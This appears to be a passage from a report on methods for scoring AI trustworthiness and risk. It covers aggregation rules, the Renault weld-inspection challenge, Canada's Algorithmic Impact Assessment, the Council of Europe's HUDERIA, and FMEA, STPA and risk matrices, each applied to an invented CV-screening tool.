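In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the combining step as "work in progress". They had worked out example measures for classification, data quality and robustness but had not yet applied the Choquet integral to a system. Even a finished method would not measure trustworthiness in the strict sense used in measurement science, because a score of 0.62 represents satisfaction with a system rather than a physical quantity.

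The programme returned to aggregation a year later in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses an arithmetic in which "adding" two numbers means taking the smaller (or, in another version, the larger) and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition. This suits rules in which the weakest attribute determines the result. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) proposes a framework for assessing AI components throughout their life. It describes many of the framework's new trust metrics as "of non-aggregative nature", so at least some of the later work seems to have moved away from a single score.

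The programme also produced more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which its partners applied to about a dozen industrial cases, including automated driving and aircraft landing. These figures come from the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The association, a non-profit that companies and laboratories founded in Brussels in September 2025, now maintains the results as open-source material and has an interest in presenting them well. Its summary gives no failure rates or comparisons with other methods.

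Research on newer kinds of AI continues in a separate four-year project. IRT SystemX, the French research institute that led Confiance.ai, announced it in *Industrial and responsible AI* (June 2026). The project covers generative AI and systems that combine neural networks with physical models or symbolic reasoning. Its partners plan about ten trials, including a chatbot for querying flight records and a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures.

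### A trial on car welds

The most detailed public trial of a combined score is a 2025 competition to automate the inspection of welds on Renault car bodies. A human operator currently inspects the welds, according to the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*. Competitors built AI components that classify photographs of welds as "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown".

The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* describes how the organisers scored each component. They gave it a score between 0 and 1 on each of six attributes, combined these scores with a weighted mean, and reported the result out of 100.

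| Attribute | What the organisers tested | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Correct answers, the cost of mistakes, and speed | 0.30 |
| Robustness | Performance under blur, changes of light, rotation and shifts of the image | 0.25 |
| Monitoring | Recognising photographs that are too poor to judge | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty | Whether stated probabilities match the actual error rates | 0.15 |
| Generalisation | Performance on types of weld absent from the training data | 0.05 |
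| Drift | Performance and detection of unusable images as conditions gradually worsen | 0.05 |

These tests measure what the component does, unlike most of the indicators in VDE SPEC 90012. To test robustness, the organisers rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 20 pixels, then recorded how performance changed as the distortion grew. To test monitoring, they mixed normal photographs with real and artificial images that did not show the weld clearly.

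The measure for the performance attribute also contains something close to a risk estimate, because the organisers weighted errors by severity. The penalty is 3,000 points for accepting a defective weld and 30 for rejecting a good one, so a missed defect counts a hundred times as much as a false alarm. Answering "unknown" loses 41 points for a defective weld and 20 for a good one, so it makes sense for a component to refer doubtful cases to a person.

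The association reports that the combined score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. This suggests that a published score can lead engineers to work on several attributes at once. It is weaker evidence that the components became more trustworthy, because IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allow competitors to submit up to five times a day and see their overall score each time, which helps them find whatever the formula rewards. The organisers also changed the formula in June, two months into the main phase on the published calendar, and the association does not say whether both scores come from the same version.

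The organisers checked the formula on made-up submissions. A perfect submission scored 100, one with 2.5 to 5% classification errors and 5% errors in detecting unusable images scored about 90, and one that always answered "unknown" scored about 10. But they had adjusted the weights and scales using such submissions, so the results mainly confirm that the formula behaves as they intended. To test whether the score predicts how well a component works in use, Renault would have to install components with different scores and count the defective welds that each let through.

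The trial used a weighted mean, although the 2023 paper had warned against assuming that attributes are independent. Under these weights, a component with 0 for monitoring and full marks for everything else would still score 80 overall, even though in a factory it would assess welds that were not visible to it.

### Whether strength in one attribute can pay for failure in another

A philosophical objection to such scores is that some attributes are not interchangeable at all. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) develop this objection in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, where they consider when a person has good grounds to rely on an AI system's output. They set three conditions: the system must communicate the limits of its competence, its users must be able to inspect and challenge its output, and it must not discount people's knowledge or credibility because of who they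 are.

Karnatak and colleagues argue that each condition guards against a different way reliance can go wrong. A system can disclose its uncertainty and be easy to inspect, yet draw on sources that leave out a whole community's knowledge. Better explanations would not supply the missing knowledge. They describe a similar case for each of the other conditions and conclude that an evaluator should check all three separately instead of averaging them. They think composite scores can still summarise performance but may hide a failure that affects only some users.

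One of their cases resembles the invented screening tool. Wilson and Caliskan tested three language models on 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions, changing only the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the comparisons by race. They favoured names associated with white men over those associated with Black men in all 27 combinations of model and occupation. Karnatak and colleagues point out that letting recruiters inspect and challenge the rankings could expose this bias but would not remove it. If inspection counted towards an average score, adding it would therefore raise the system's score even though names still affected its rankings.

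The objection is convincing against weighted sums, but the four-step method does not require $F$ to be one. An assessor could set a threshold for each attribute, give a system 0 if it misses any of them, and otherwise take an average. This rule meets all three of the programme's conditions. With a fairness threshold of 0.5, the screening tool would get 0 and the rival would keep its 0.6. The rule also fits the definition that Karnatak and colleagues use, under which a surplus on one condition cannot compensate for another that falls below its threshold.

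A minimum rule also respects the objection, but it requires the attributes to share a scale. To say that a tool's fairness is worse than its documentation, an assessor must compare, for example, 0.5 on one with 0.6 on the other. Some philosophers, whom Karnatak and colleagues follow, doubt that such different values fit on a single scale. Thresholds avoid this problem because the assessor can set each one in its own units, such as a selection ratio for fairness and a percentage of missing entries for data.

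Thresholds treat nearly equal scores differently, so a tool at 0.49 fails while one at 0.51 passes. Someone also has to choose the threshold. Karnatak and colleagues say that it should depend on the risks, users and consequences of the particular use, but they offer no validated way to measure whether a system has reached it. A company that builds weld inspectors could estimate what a missed defect costs. It is much less clear how an employer would set a minimum fairness score without asking what happens to the people the tool rejects.

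### Scores from a graph of components

Both the weights and the thresholds depend on human judgement. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to reduce that dependence by borrowing two algorithms for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if many important pages link to it. TrustRank starts from "seed" pages that people have judged trustworthy and passes trust along the links from there.

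In place of web pages, Papademas and colleagues use the parts of an AI system and the requirements on a European checklist for trustworthy AI. A link from one item to another means that the first relies on the second. The TrustRank score of an item $p$ is

$$T(p) = (1 - \alpha)\,S(p) + \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{T(q)}{L(q)}$$

where $S(p)$ is 1 for a seed and 0 for anything else, the sum covers every item $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links leaving $q$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much trust comes through the links rather than directly from being a seed. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle, rescaling them each time so that they add up to 1.

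Papademas and colleagues tried this on two hypothetical systems. In the one for transparency, traceability scored 0.48 when the seeds were the three aspects of transparency, and 0.11 when they were three of the system's components. Scores also depend on the direction of the links. Components tend to score higher if the links run from requirements down to components, and requirements tend to score higher if the links run upwards. People still draw the graph and choose the seeds, so the method is less free of subjective judgement than its authors hope.

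Construct validity is a more serious problem, because the calculation uses the links and the seeds but no test of how the system behaves. Two screening tools with the same diagram and seeds would get identical scores even if one shortlisted men and women equally and the other rejected every woman. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that connections alone cannot capture trustworthiness, and that they lacked detailed data on the structure of real systems.

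Their comparison of the two algorithms has a more modest use in choosing which components to monitor. They recommend monitoring those with a high PageRank score and a low TrustRank score, because much of the system relies on them but they have few connections to anything people already trust. In the screening tool, the ranking model could easily be one of these components, so an assessor with little time would do well to test it before rechecking the energy records.

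## Scoring possible harm to people: Canada's impact assessment and the Council of Europe's method

Two methods from public bodies start from the people a system could harm rather than from its attributes. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to score a system's possible effects, and the score determines which safeguards a department must put in place. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a method for judging how badly a system could damage human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

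### Who must complete Canada's assessment

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is compulsory under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, launched the directive in 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. The tax agency and the armed forces are exempt.

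A department needs an assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This applies whether the system uses AI or fixed rules, and whether or not an official makes the final decision. It covers systems that only show the official a score or a summary, as well as pilots that affect real applicants. Laboratory tests are exempt, as is software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

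The guide's examples include AI tools that filter CVs for interviews. A federal department, unlike a private employer, would therefore need an assessment if it ran the invented screening tool, even though recruiters can overrule the rankings.

The department fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

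### How the answers become a level

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes largely by their purpose, but Canada calculates a level from the answers to 106 questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated on 28 May 2026, gives the current scoring. Of the questions, 65 are about risk:

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum score |
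|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating; whether the clients include disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities; who built it and who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and ecosystems; how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them | 20 | 52 |
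| Data | Personal information, security classification, measures against bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The points add up to the raw impact score, but the questions about impact supply only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would get 31% of the maximum, which counts as "moderate impact". A real system is unlikely to score like that, because one with grave effects would also get points for the kind of decision it makes. Still, adding the points lets harmless data offset serious effects on people, much as good energy records offset a missing bias analysis in VDE's average.

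The other 41 questions produce a mitigation score of up to 77 points. Ten of these are for consulting people inside and outside the government. The remaining 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score:

$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

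Here $R$ is the raw impact score, $M$ is the mitigation score and $S$ is the current score. The threshold works out at 61.6 points, so a department with 62 gets the full deduction and one with 61 gets nothing. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
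| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | The Treasury Board |

The score ranges are current, but the duties come from the directive's April 2023 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have changed only one duty in the table, by having an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II.

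Other duties increase with the level. In the 2023 text, staff training ranges from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with a check that staff have completed them. From Level II upwards, the department must analyse how the project would affect people of different genders and other groups.

Some duties apply at every level. The department must consult its lawyers, monitor the system's results and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must also test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes in its summary of the directive.

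### How the screening tool drops a level

Suppose the screening tool has a raw score of 55%, or about 93 points. That puts it at Level III, where a recruiter must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the tool. Now suppose the department documents enough safeguards to reach 62 mitigation points. Its score falls to

$$0.85 \times 55\% = 46.75\%$$

and the tool moves to Level II. The department may now let the tool reject applicants with no recruiter involved, and under the 2023 text nobody senior has to approve it.

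The department can get the deduction without changing anything for the applicants. If half of the 10,000 are women, the tool could still shortlist 1,000 men and 700 women. Many of the mitigation questions are about whether the department has a process, such as one to ensure that its data are representative and unbiased, and it can answer yes before the process has produced a result. It can also miss 15 of the 77 points and still get the deduction, so strong privacy measures and a good audit trail can make up for weak work on bias. It doesn't need to have consulted anyone, because the other measures alone are worth 67 points.

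The deduction treats documented measures as if they had reduced the risk. To estimate residual risk, the department would have to apply a measure and then check the shortlists again. If the gap between 20% and 14% persisted and women were as well qualified as men, the risk to women would be as high as before, even if the department had documented every measure.

A system could drop from Level IV to Level III in the same way, for example from a raw score of 80% to 68%. Under the 2023 text, it would then need one expert reviewer instead of two, and approval from the deputy head instead of the Treasury Board.

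Another weakness is that the Government of Canada instructs teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it has the opposite effect for the risk questions. One impact topic is how well the system performs for people with different personal characteristics. A team that had never measured this for women would have to pick the lowest-scoring answer, which could lower the level the tool assigns.

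At Level II the screening tool would still need an expert review and a gender analysis, and it would need bias testing at any level. A department that carried out these duties properly would probably notice the gap, but it is less clear what it should do next. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people who had to apply it were looking for "the bar that they'd need to meet", but that nobody had developed one (transcript at openparliament.ca). A department could find that women's chances of being shortlisted were 0.7 times men's and still not know whether that was acceptable.

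### Published assessments

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the defence department had failed to carry out an assessment in one case. Departments have since published others. The Treasury Board team that oversees the tool calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy and data governance research group.

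It is hard to say how many assessments there should be, because some government uses of AI do not involve decisions about people's rights or interests. When the government compiled its first public register of AI systems in 2025, it had to combine the assessments with other sources, including parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests.

One published example is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps sort the employment insurance workload. The system has a raw score of 30. Its mitigation score of 29 brought no deduction, so its current score is also 30. It is at Level I, and the document lists no requirement for peer review, a gender analysis or notice to the public. According to the document, officers recalculate a file if the client enquires about it. Outsiders can therefore check which safeguards the department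 relied on, and may notice that this one depends on clients knowing to ask.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes another completed assessment, for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. Officials had to answer questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" with yes or no, and had no space to elaborate. The questions about training data asked only for the general type of data. The paper concludes that the form covers a system's effects but gives little information about why the system might cause harm. If the screening tool caused harm because its model learned from CVs of mostly male employees, such a form could record that the stakes are high without mentioning that cause.

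The June 2025 update addresses some of this criticism by adding more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more room to explain the answers. It may also help assessors agree, since two teams can easily interpret "very high" differently if neither has to give its reasons.

Agreement probably also depends on who does the scoring. In its instructions for the tool, the Government of Canada recommends a multi-disciplinary team with expertise in the people served, business processes, data and system design. This sensible advice implies that a team of programmers could give the same system a different score than a team that included lawyers and caseworkers. The government's description of the tool reports no trial in which two teams scored the same system independently.

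It also does not report whether systems at higher levels go on to cause more harm. The November 2024 draft would have made that easier to study by requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and each time a human overruled a system, which researchers could then compare with the levels. The records would also show that recruiters almost never overrule the screening tool, which matters if the department counts human review as a safeguard. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register, argues more generally that impact assessments work only as well as an institution's incentives and practices allow.

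### How HUDERIA rates possible harms

The Council of Europe's method is more a procedure than a form. A committee that met from 2019 to 2021 asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a proposal. On 28 November 2024, a successor committee adopted the resulting *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". Public bodies and companies can use it, but it is not binding. It accompanies the Council's Framework Convention on AI, which Digital Watch's *Pre 2* (2025) calls the first binding international treaty on AI regulation.

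An assessment has four parts:

1. Examine the system's purpose, design and setting for sources of risk, and decide how thorough the rest of the assessment needs to be.
2. Consult the people whom the system could affect.
3. Rate the possible impacts on their rights, on democracy and on the rule of law.
4. Write a plan to prevent or reduce those impacts, and repeat the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

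The ratings in the third part build on four variables, which the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* calls scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three describe how severe the harm would be. Scale is how serious it would be for those who suffer it, scope is how many people would suffer it, and reversibility is how far anyone could restore their situation afterwards. Probability is how likely the harm is to happen.

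The screening tool could make a well-qualified woman lose the chance of a job. This harm is serious in scale, though not life-threatening, and its scope could include any of the women who apply each year. A recruiter can reverse the mistake while the job is still open, but hardly once someone else has started work. The gap in shortlisting rates makes the harm plausible, but nobody can say how probable it is without a bias analysis. An assessor might reasonably call this a high risk. A leak of the CVs would affect both men and women and be even harder to reverse, but good security could make it unlikely enough for the assessor to rate it lower.

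Separating the variables keeps the number of victims from determining the whole rating. A harm to 50 people can still be grave, and the assessor has to record how grave it is before considering how few people it affects. But someone must then combine the four judgements into one rating, and two assessors may weight them differently.

The Council used a hiring system as its own example when it announced the method. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* reports that if the system proved to be biased against certain groups, the organisation could adjust the algorithm or introduce human controls. In the invented case, human controls already exist and do very little, so adjusting the algorithm looks like the better choice.

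HUDERIA has less of a track record than the Canadian tool. The Council launched an online platform and a training academy for it in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. In *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, the auditing firm BABL AI expected the pilots then under way to inform an updated version in early 2026, but gave no results from them. In February 2026, a one-sentence Council of Europe decision, *HUDERIA Model* (2026), recorded that representatives of the member states "took note" of more detailed materials for the first part of the assessment. The decision does not mention the pilots, so it remains open whether different teams reach the same ratings or whether the plans they write prevent any harm.

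### Taking the highest risk

Rating rights one at a time leaves the question of what to report about the system as a whole. Canada adds everything up. The strictest alternative is the maximum rule, under which the overall risk is the highest risk to any right:

$$R = \max(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the ratings for the separate risks. This is the counterpart of the minimum rule for attributes.

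Suppose the department can afford only one improvement to the screening tool. It could give applicants better explanations, or it could collect data on their gender and use them to correct the ranking. These ratings are invented:

| Risk | Tool today | Better explanations | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women | High | High | Moderate |
| Rejection without a reason | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
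| Misuse of personal data | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Highest risk | High | High | Moderate |

If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the tool's total is 6 today. Better explanations would lower it to 5, while a corrected ranking would leave it at 6. A department that wanted the lowest total would therefore improve the explanations without addressing the discrimination. Under the maximum rule, better explanations would not lower the overall risk, which cannot fall until the risk of discrimination does.

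Under this rule, lowering one risk never compensates for another that stays high. The rule does allow some trade-offs below that level. For example, correcting the ranking raises the risk to personal data from low to moderate, which the rule permits because no risk is high any more.

The maximum rule needs less information than a sum, because an assessor only has to know that high is worse than moderate, not by how much. As with the minimum, the ratings still have to share a scale, so that a "high" risk to privacy is about as bad as a "high" risk of discrimination.

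The rule also shares the minimum's main drawback, because it gives a tool with one high risk the same result as a tool with five. If every recruitment system has at least one high risk, a department cannot use the overall rating to choose between them and would have to compare the separate ratings.

### Kaminski's objection

The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski doubts that risk is the right basis for regulating AI. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she compares risk regulation in the United States and the EU and finds that it mostly treats risk as something to quantify and add up across society. She objects that nobody can quantify the violation of a fundamental right, and that adding up risks invites society-wide trade-offs in which an individual's injury, and any compensation for it, can be overlooked.

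The screening tool illustrates her worry. Suppose it saves the department a lot of money and fills jobs faster, and correcting it would cost more than the department thinks the remaining harm is worth. A calculation for society as a whole might then support leaving the tool as it is. The harm to the woman the tool wrongly rejected would be a small part of the total, although she may have a claim of her own under discrimination law.

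One reply is that ratings such as "high" and "moderate" only rank problems, so that a department with limited time deals with the gravest first, and are not meant to measure a violation. A hospital similarly decides which patients to see first without claiming to know how many broken arms equal one heart attack. The maximum rule strengthens this reply because it never adds one person's injury to another's convenience.

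The reply works fairly well for HUDERIA, as long as assessors keep the ratings as words. If they convert the ratings to numbers and do arithmetic with them, they run into difficulties that safety engineers know well from hazard analysis. The reply works less well for Canada's assessment, where the numbers rank problems but can also determine whether a human has to look at an application before the system rejects it. A score of 46.75% instead of 55% can remove that requirement.

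It does not address Kaminski's point about compensation. Even a perfect order of priorities only helps a department prevent harm, and some harm will happen anyway. The Canadian directive helps with this in part by requiring departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision. But a woman who learns only that she was not shortlisted has little reason to suspect discrimination, since only someone with access to all the applications can see the difference between 20% and 14%.

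## Hazard analysis: methods from safety engineering applied to machine learning

Canada's questionnaire records how bad a system's effects could be but gives little information about what would cause them. Safety engineers have methods for finding such causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from what people could lose and look for unsafe decisions by the people and software that control the system.

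### FMEA: rating each failure

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the steps of an FMEA:

1. List the functions of a system, or the steps of a process.
2. List the ways each one can go wrong, known as failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure, and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause, and rate how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10.
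5. Describe how someone could detect the failure, and rate detection from 1 (very likely to notice it) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three ratings, and deal with the highest results first.

The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Here is part of an FMEA for the CV-screening tool, with invented ratings:

| Step | Failure mode | Possible cause | S | O | D | RPN |
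|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reviews the ranking | Accepts a wrong ranking unchanged | Little time, and trust in the tool | 8 | 9 | 8 | 576 |
| Model ranks applicants | Ranks qualified women too low | Training CVs came mostly from men | 8 | 7 | 9 | 504 |
| Software reads the CV | Misreads an unusual layout | Few such layouts in the training data | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Employer stores the CVs | Someone steals and publishes them | Weak passwords | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

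Someone working from a list of attributes could easily miss the failure in the top row, where the recruiters' review never catches a mistake. Complete logs of the recruiters' decisions count in a system's favor under VDE's specification, but in an FMEA that review is a failed step, however good the logs are.

But the team will include the row only if it treats the recruiters as part of the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA for AI that includes human and organisational conditions. One is automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, which affects whether anyone detects a technical failure.

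The team also has to decide what counts as going wrong. If it defines the model's function as "predict whom our recruiters would have shortlisted", and past recruiters favoured men, then a model that ranks women low is performing its function, and the team would drop the second row from the table.

### What the multiplication hides

The stolen CVs (10 × 2 × 5) and the misread layout (5 × 5 × 4) both score 100, although few people would consider a rare disaster and a fairly common nuisance equally urgent. A failure that is as severe and as frequent as possible, but certain to be noticed, also scores 100 (10 × 10 × 1).

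Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) is unsound. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings.

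A one-point disagreement about severity can also change the risk score by very different amounts. If occurrence and detection are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If occurrence is 3 and detection is 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, although most people would worry more about the more severe failure.

This matters most when a team uses a cut-off. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examined failures further if they scored at least 100, partly to keep the number manageable. With that cut-off, an employer would look into the misread layouts but not into a failure rated 10 × 3 × 3, which scores 90.

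The detection rating can mislead in another way. Suppose the employer starts comparing men's and women's results every month, which improves the detection rating for the biased ranking from 9 to 2 and lowers its RPN from 504 to 112. The comparison is worth doing, but it comes too late for the women the tool rejected that month, and it helps later applicants only if somebody corrects the model.

### Risk matrices and Cox's result

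Many teams use a risk matrix instead of multiplying. They put likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and read the rating from a table. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, give one for unfair treatment:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
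| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

"Systemic" means that the hazard is built into the process and will recur until someone changes it. If the screening tool does rank qualified women too low, the impact is at least high and the likelihood is systemic, so the risk is critical. A matrix avoids the dubious multiplication of likelihood and impact scores and shows everyone which combinations the team considers worst.

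The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that a risk matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. For example, a simple matrix might count a likelihood of 50% or more as high, and harm to 50 or more people as high. Two low values make a low risk, and one high value makes a medium risk. A 40% chance of harming 40 people is then rated low and a 60% chance of harming 10 people is rated medium, although the expected number of people harmed is 16 in the first case and 6 in the second.

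| Hazard | Chance this year | Women wrongly rejected if it happens | Expected number | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update scrambles some rankings | 40% | 40 | 16 | Low |
| The upload form fails on one kind of phone | 60% | 10 | 6 | Medium |

The faulty update has the larger expected harm but the lower rating, because its likelihood and severity both fall just below a boundary. Cox found that the errors are worst when the likely hazards are mild and the severe ones are unlikely. In that case, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Many workplaces have roughly this pattern of hazards.

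The matrix ranks the two hazards in the example in the wrong order even if we reject expected harm as the general measure, because both hazards cause the same harm. The AI Ethics Impact Group argued against that measure when discussing its own matrix, and its objection is fair when the harms are of different kinds.

Practitioners reply more convincingly that they need a rough sorting rather than an exact order. A radiotherapy team in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a collection of conference abstracts, divided 81 process steps into three equal groups by their average risk priority number (RPN). After discussion, it recommended moving only ten steps to a different group. The team concluded that people disagree much more about the numbers than about whether a risk is high, intermediate or low. However, it was reviewing its own grouping, and the differences between groups were tiny.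 A step that scored 93.5 was classed as high risk, while one that scored 91.4 was classed as intermediate.

Ratings seem good enough for deciding which failures a team should discuss first, but they are a weak basis for deciding that a failure needs no attention.

### STPA: unsafe control when nothing has failed

STPA comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is much newer than FMEA. It has no ratings. For the screening tool, an analyst would go through four steps:

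1. List the people with a stake in the system, what they value, and what they could lose. Women who apply could lose a fair chance of a job, and the employer could lose good candidates. The hazard is a state that can lead to these losses, such as a process that keeps rejecting qualified women.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they get. Managers instruct recruiters and commission the software, developers train the model, and recruiters accept or overrule its rankings.
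3. Go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Some results might be:

| Who acts | Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Accepts a ranking that puts a qualified woman too low | Sees only the shortlist, so the mistake is invisible |
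| Manager | Never asks for results by gender | No report contains them, and nobody has complained |
| Developer | Corrects the model after the jobs are gone | Hears about problems only at the annual review |
| Manager | Stops the monthly comparison after one good quarter | Assumes the problem is solved |

The diagram also reveals problems that arise even when every part works as intended. Suppose the model accurately predicts past recruiters' choices, current recruiters follow the employer's instruction to rely on it, and the developers retrain it on the resulting shortlists. The model then learns to produce similar shortlists. An analyst who checks each part separately could find no fault, but the control diagram shows a loop that carries no information about rejected applicants. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* says STPA was created because of such interactions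 between working components, and warns that analysts should expect to assess more variables than with older methods.

The recruiters' role also looks different in the STPA. The FMEA counted them as a step with a high occurrence rating, and the obvious remedy was to train them. The STPA suggests that training would achieve little while they see only the shortlist. Showing them a random sample of rejected CVs would at least make it possible for them to notice a mistake.

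STPA has weaknesses too. It does not rate unsafe actions, so an employer that finds a hundred of them needs another way to decide which to tackle first. It also misses hazards tied to losses that nobody listed, and influences left out of the diagram, such as a job advertisement that discourages women from applying. Some researchers therefore use both FMEA and STPA. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, on autonomous ships, cites two comparisons that found STPA best at covering the important hazards. It also cites a study of automatic car brakes in which FMEA, STPA and two other methods all had advantages and disadvantages.

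### What practitioners thought

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, using a car tyre as the example for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and a new surgical technique for system theoretic process analysis (STPA). Participants then discussed how they would apply each method to a system they knew.

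Participants strongly agreed that both methods would add structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA begins with the people affected, and several said FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. An ethicist warned that any STPA diagram replaces social life with simplified proxies.

Participants worried about how to rate harms. One research scientist said of future social harms that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Participants also asked whether a severity rating should count losses to the company, its users or society. Depending on the answer, biased ranking could be at the top of the screening tool's list of hazards or near the bottom.

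The largest obstacle was within the companies, which reward product teams for launches that a risk analysis can delay. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of the obstacles than of how well the methods work.

### A trial on an image generator

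A year later, much of the same team tried both methods on software that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and a film-maker's use of the product for a client.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
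|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Rismani and colleagues did not alter either method to look for social harm, but they found some with both. Of the 22 failure modes in data preparation, 12 had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove other languages could also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the software might not recognise words used by artists from those groups. The team knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

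STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. Neither testing the finished model nor grading the written requirements would reveal that cause.

The trial shows that analysts can identify plausible hazards with a few days' work and without access to a model's inner workings. It does not reliably compare the two methods, because the same person led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next. None of the analysts had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their results mainly against published literature. They acknowledged that predictions of failures that have not yet happened are hard to validate.

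### Hiring processes and AI agents

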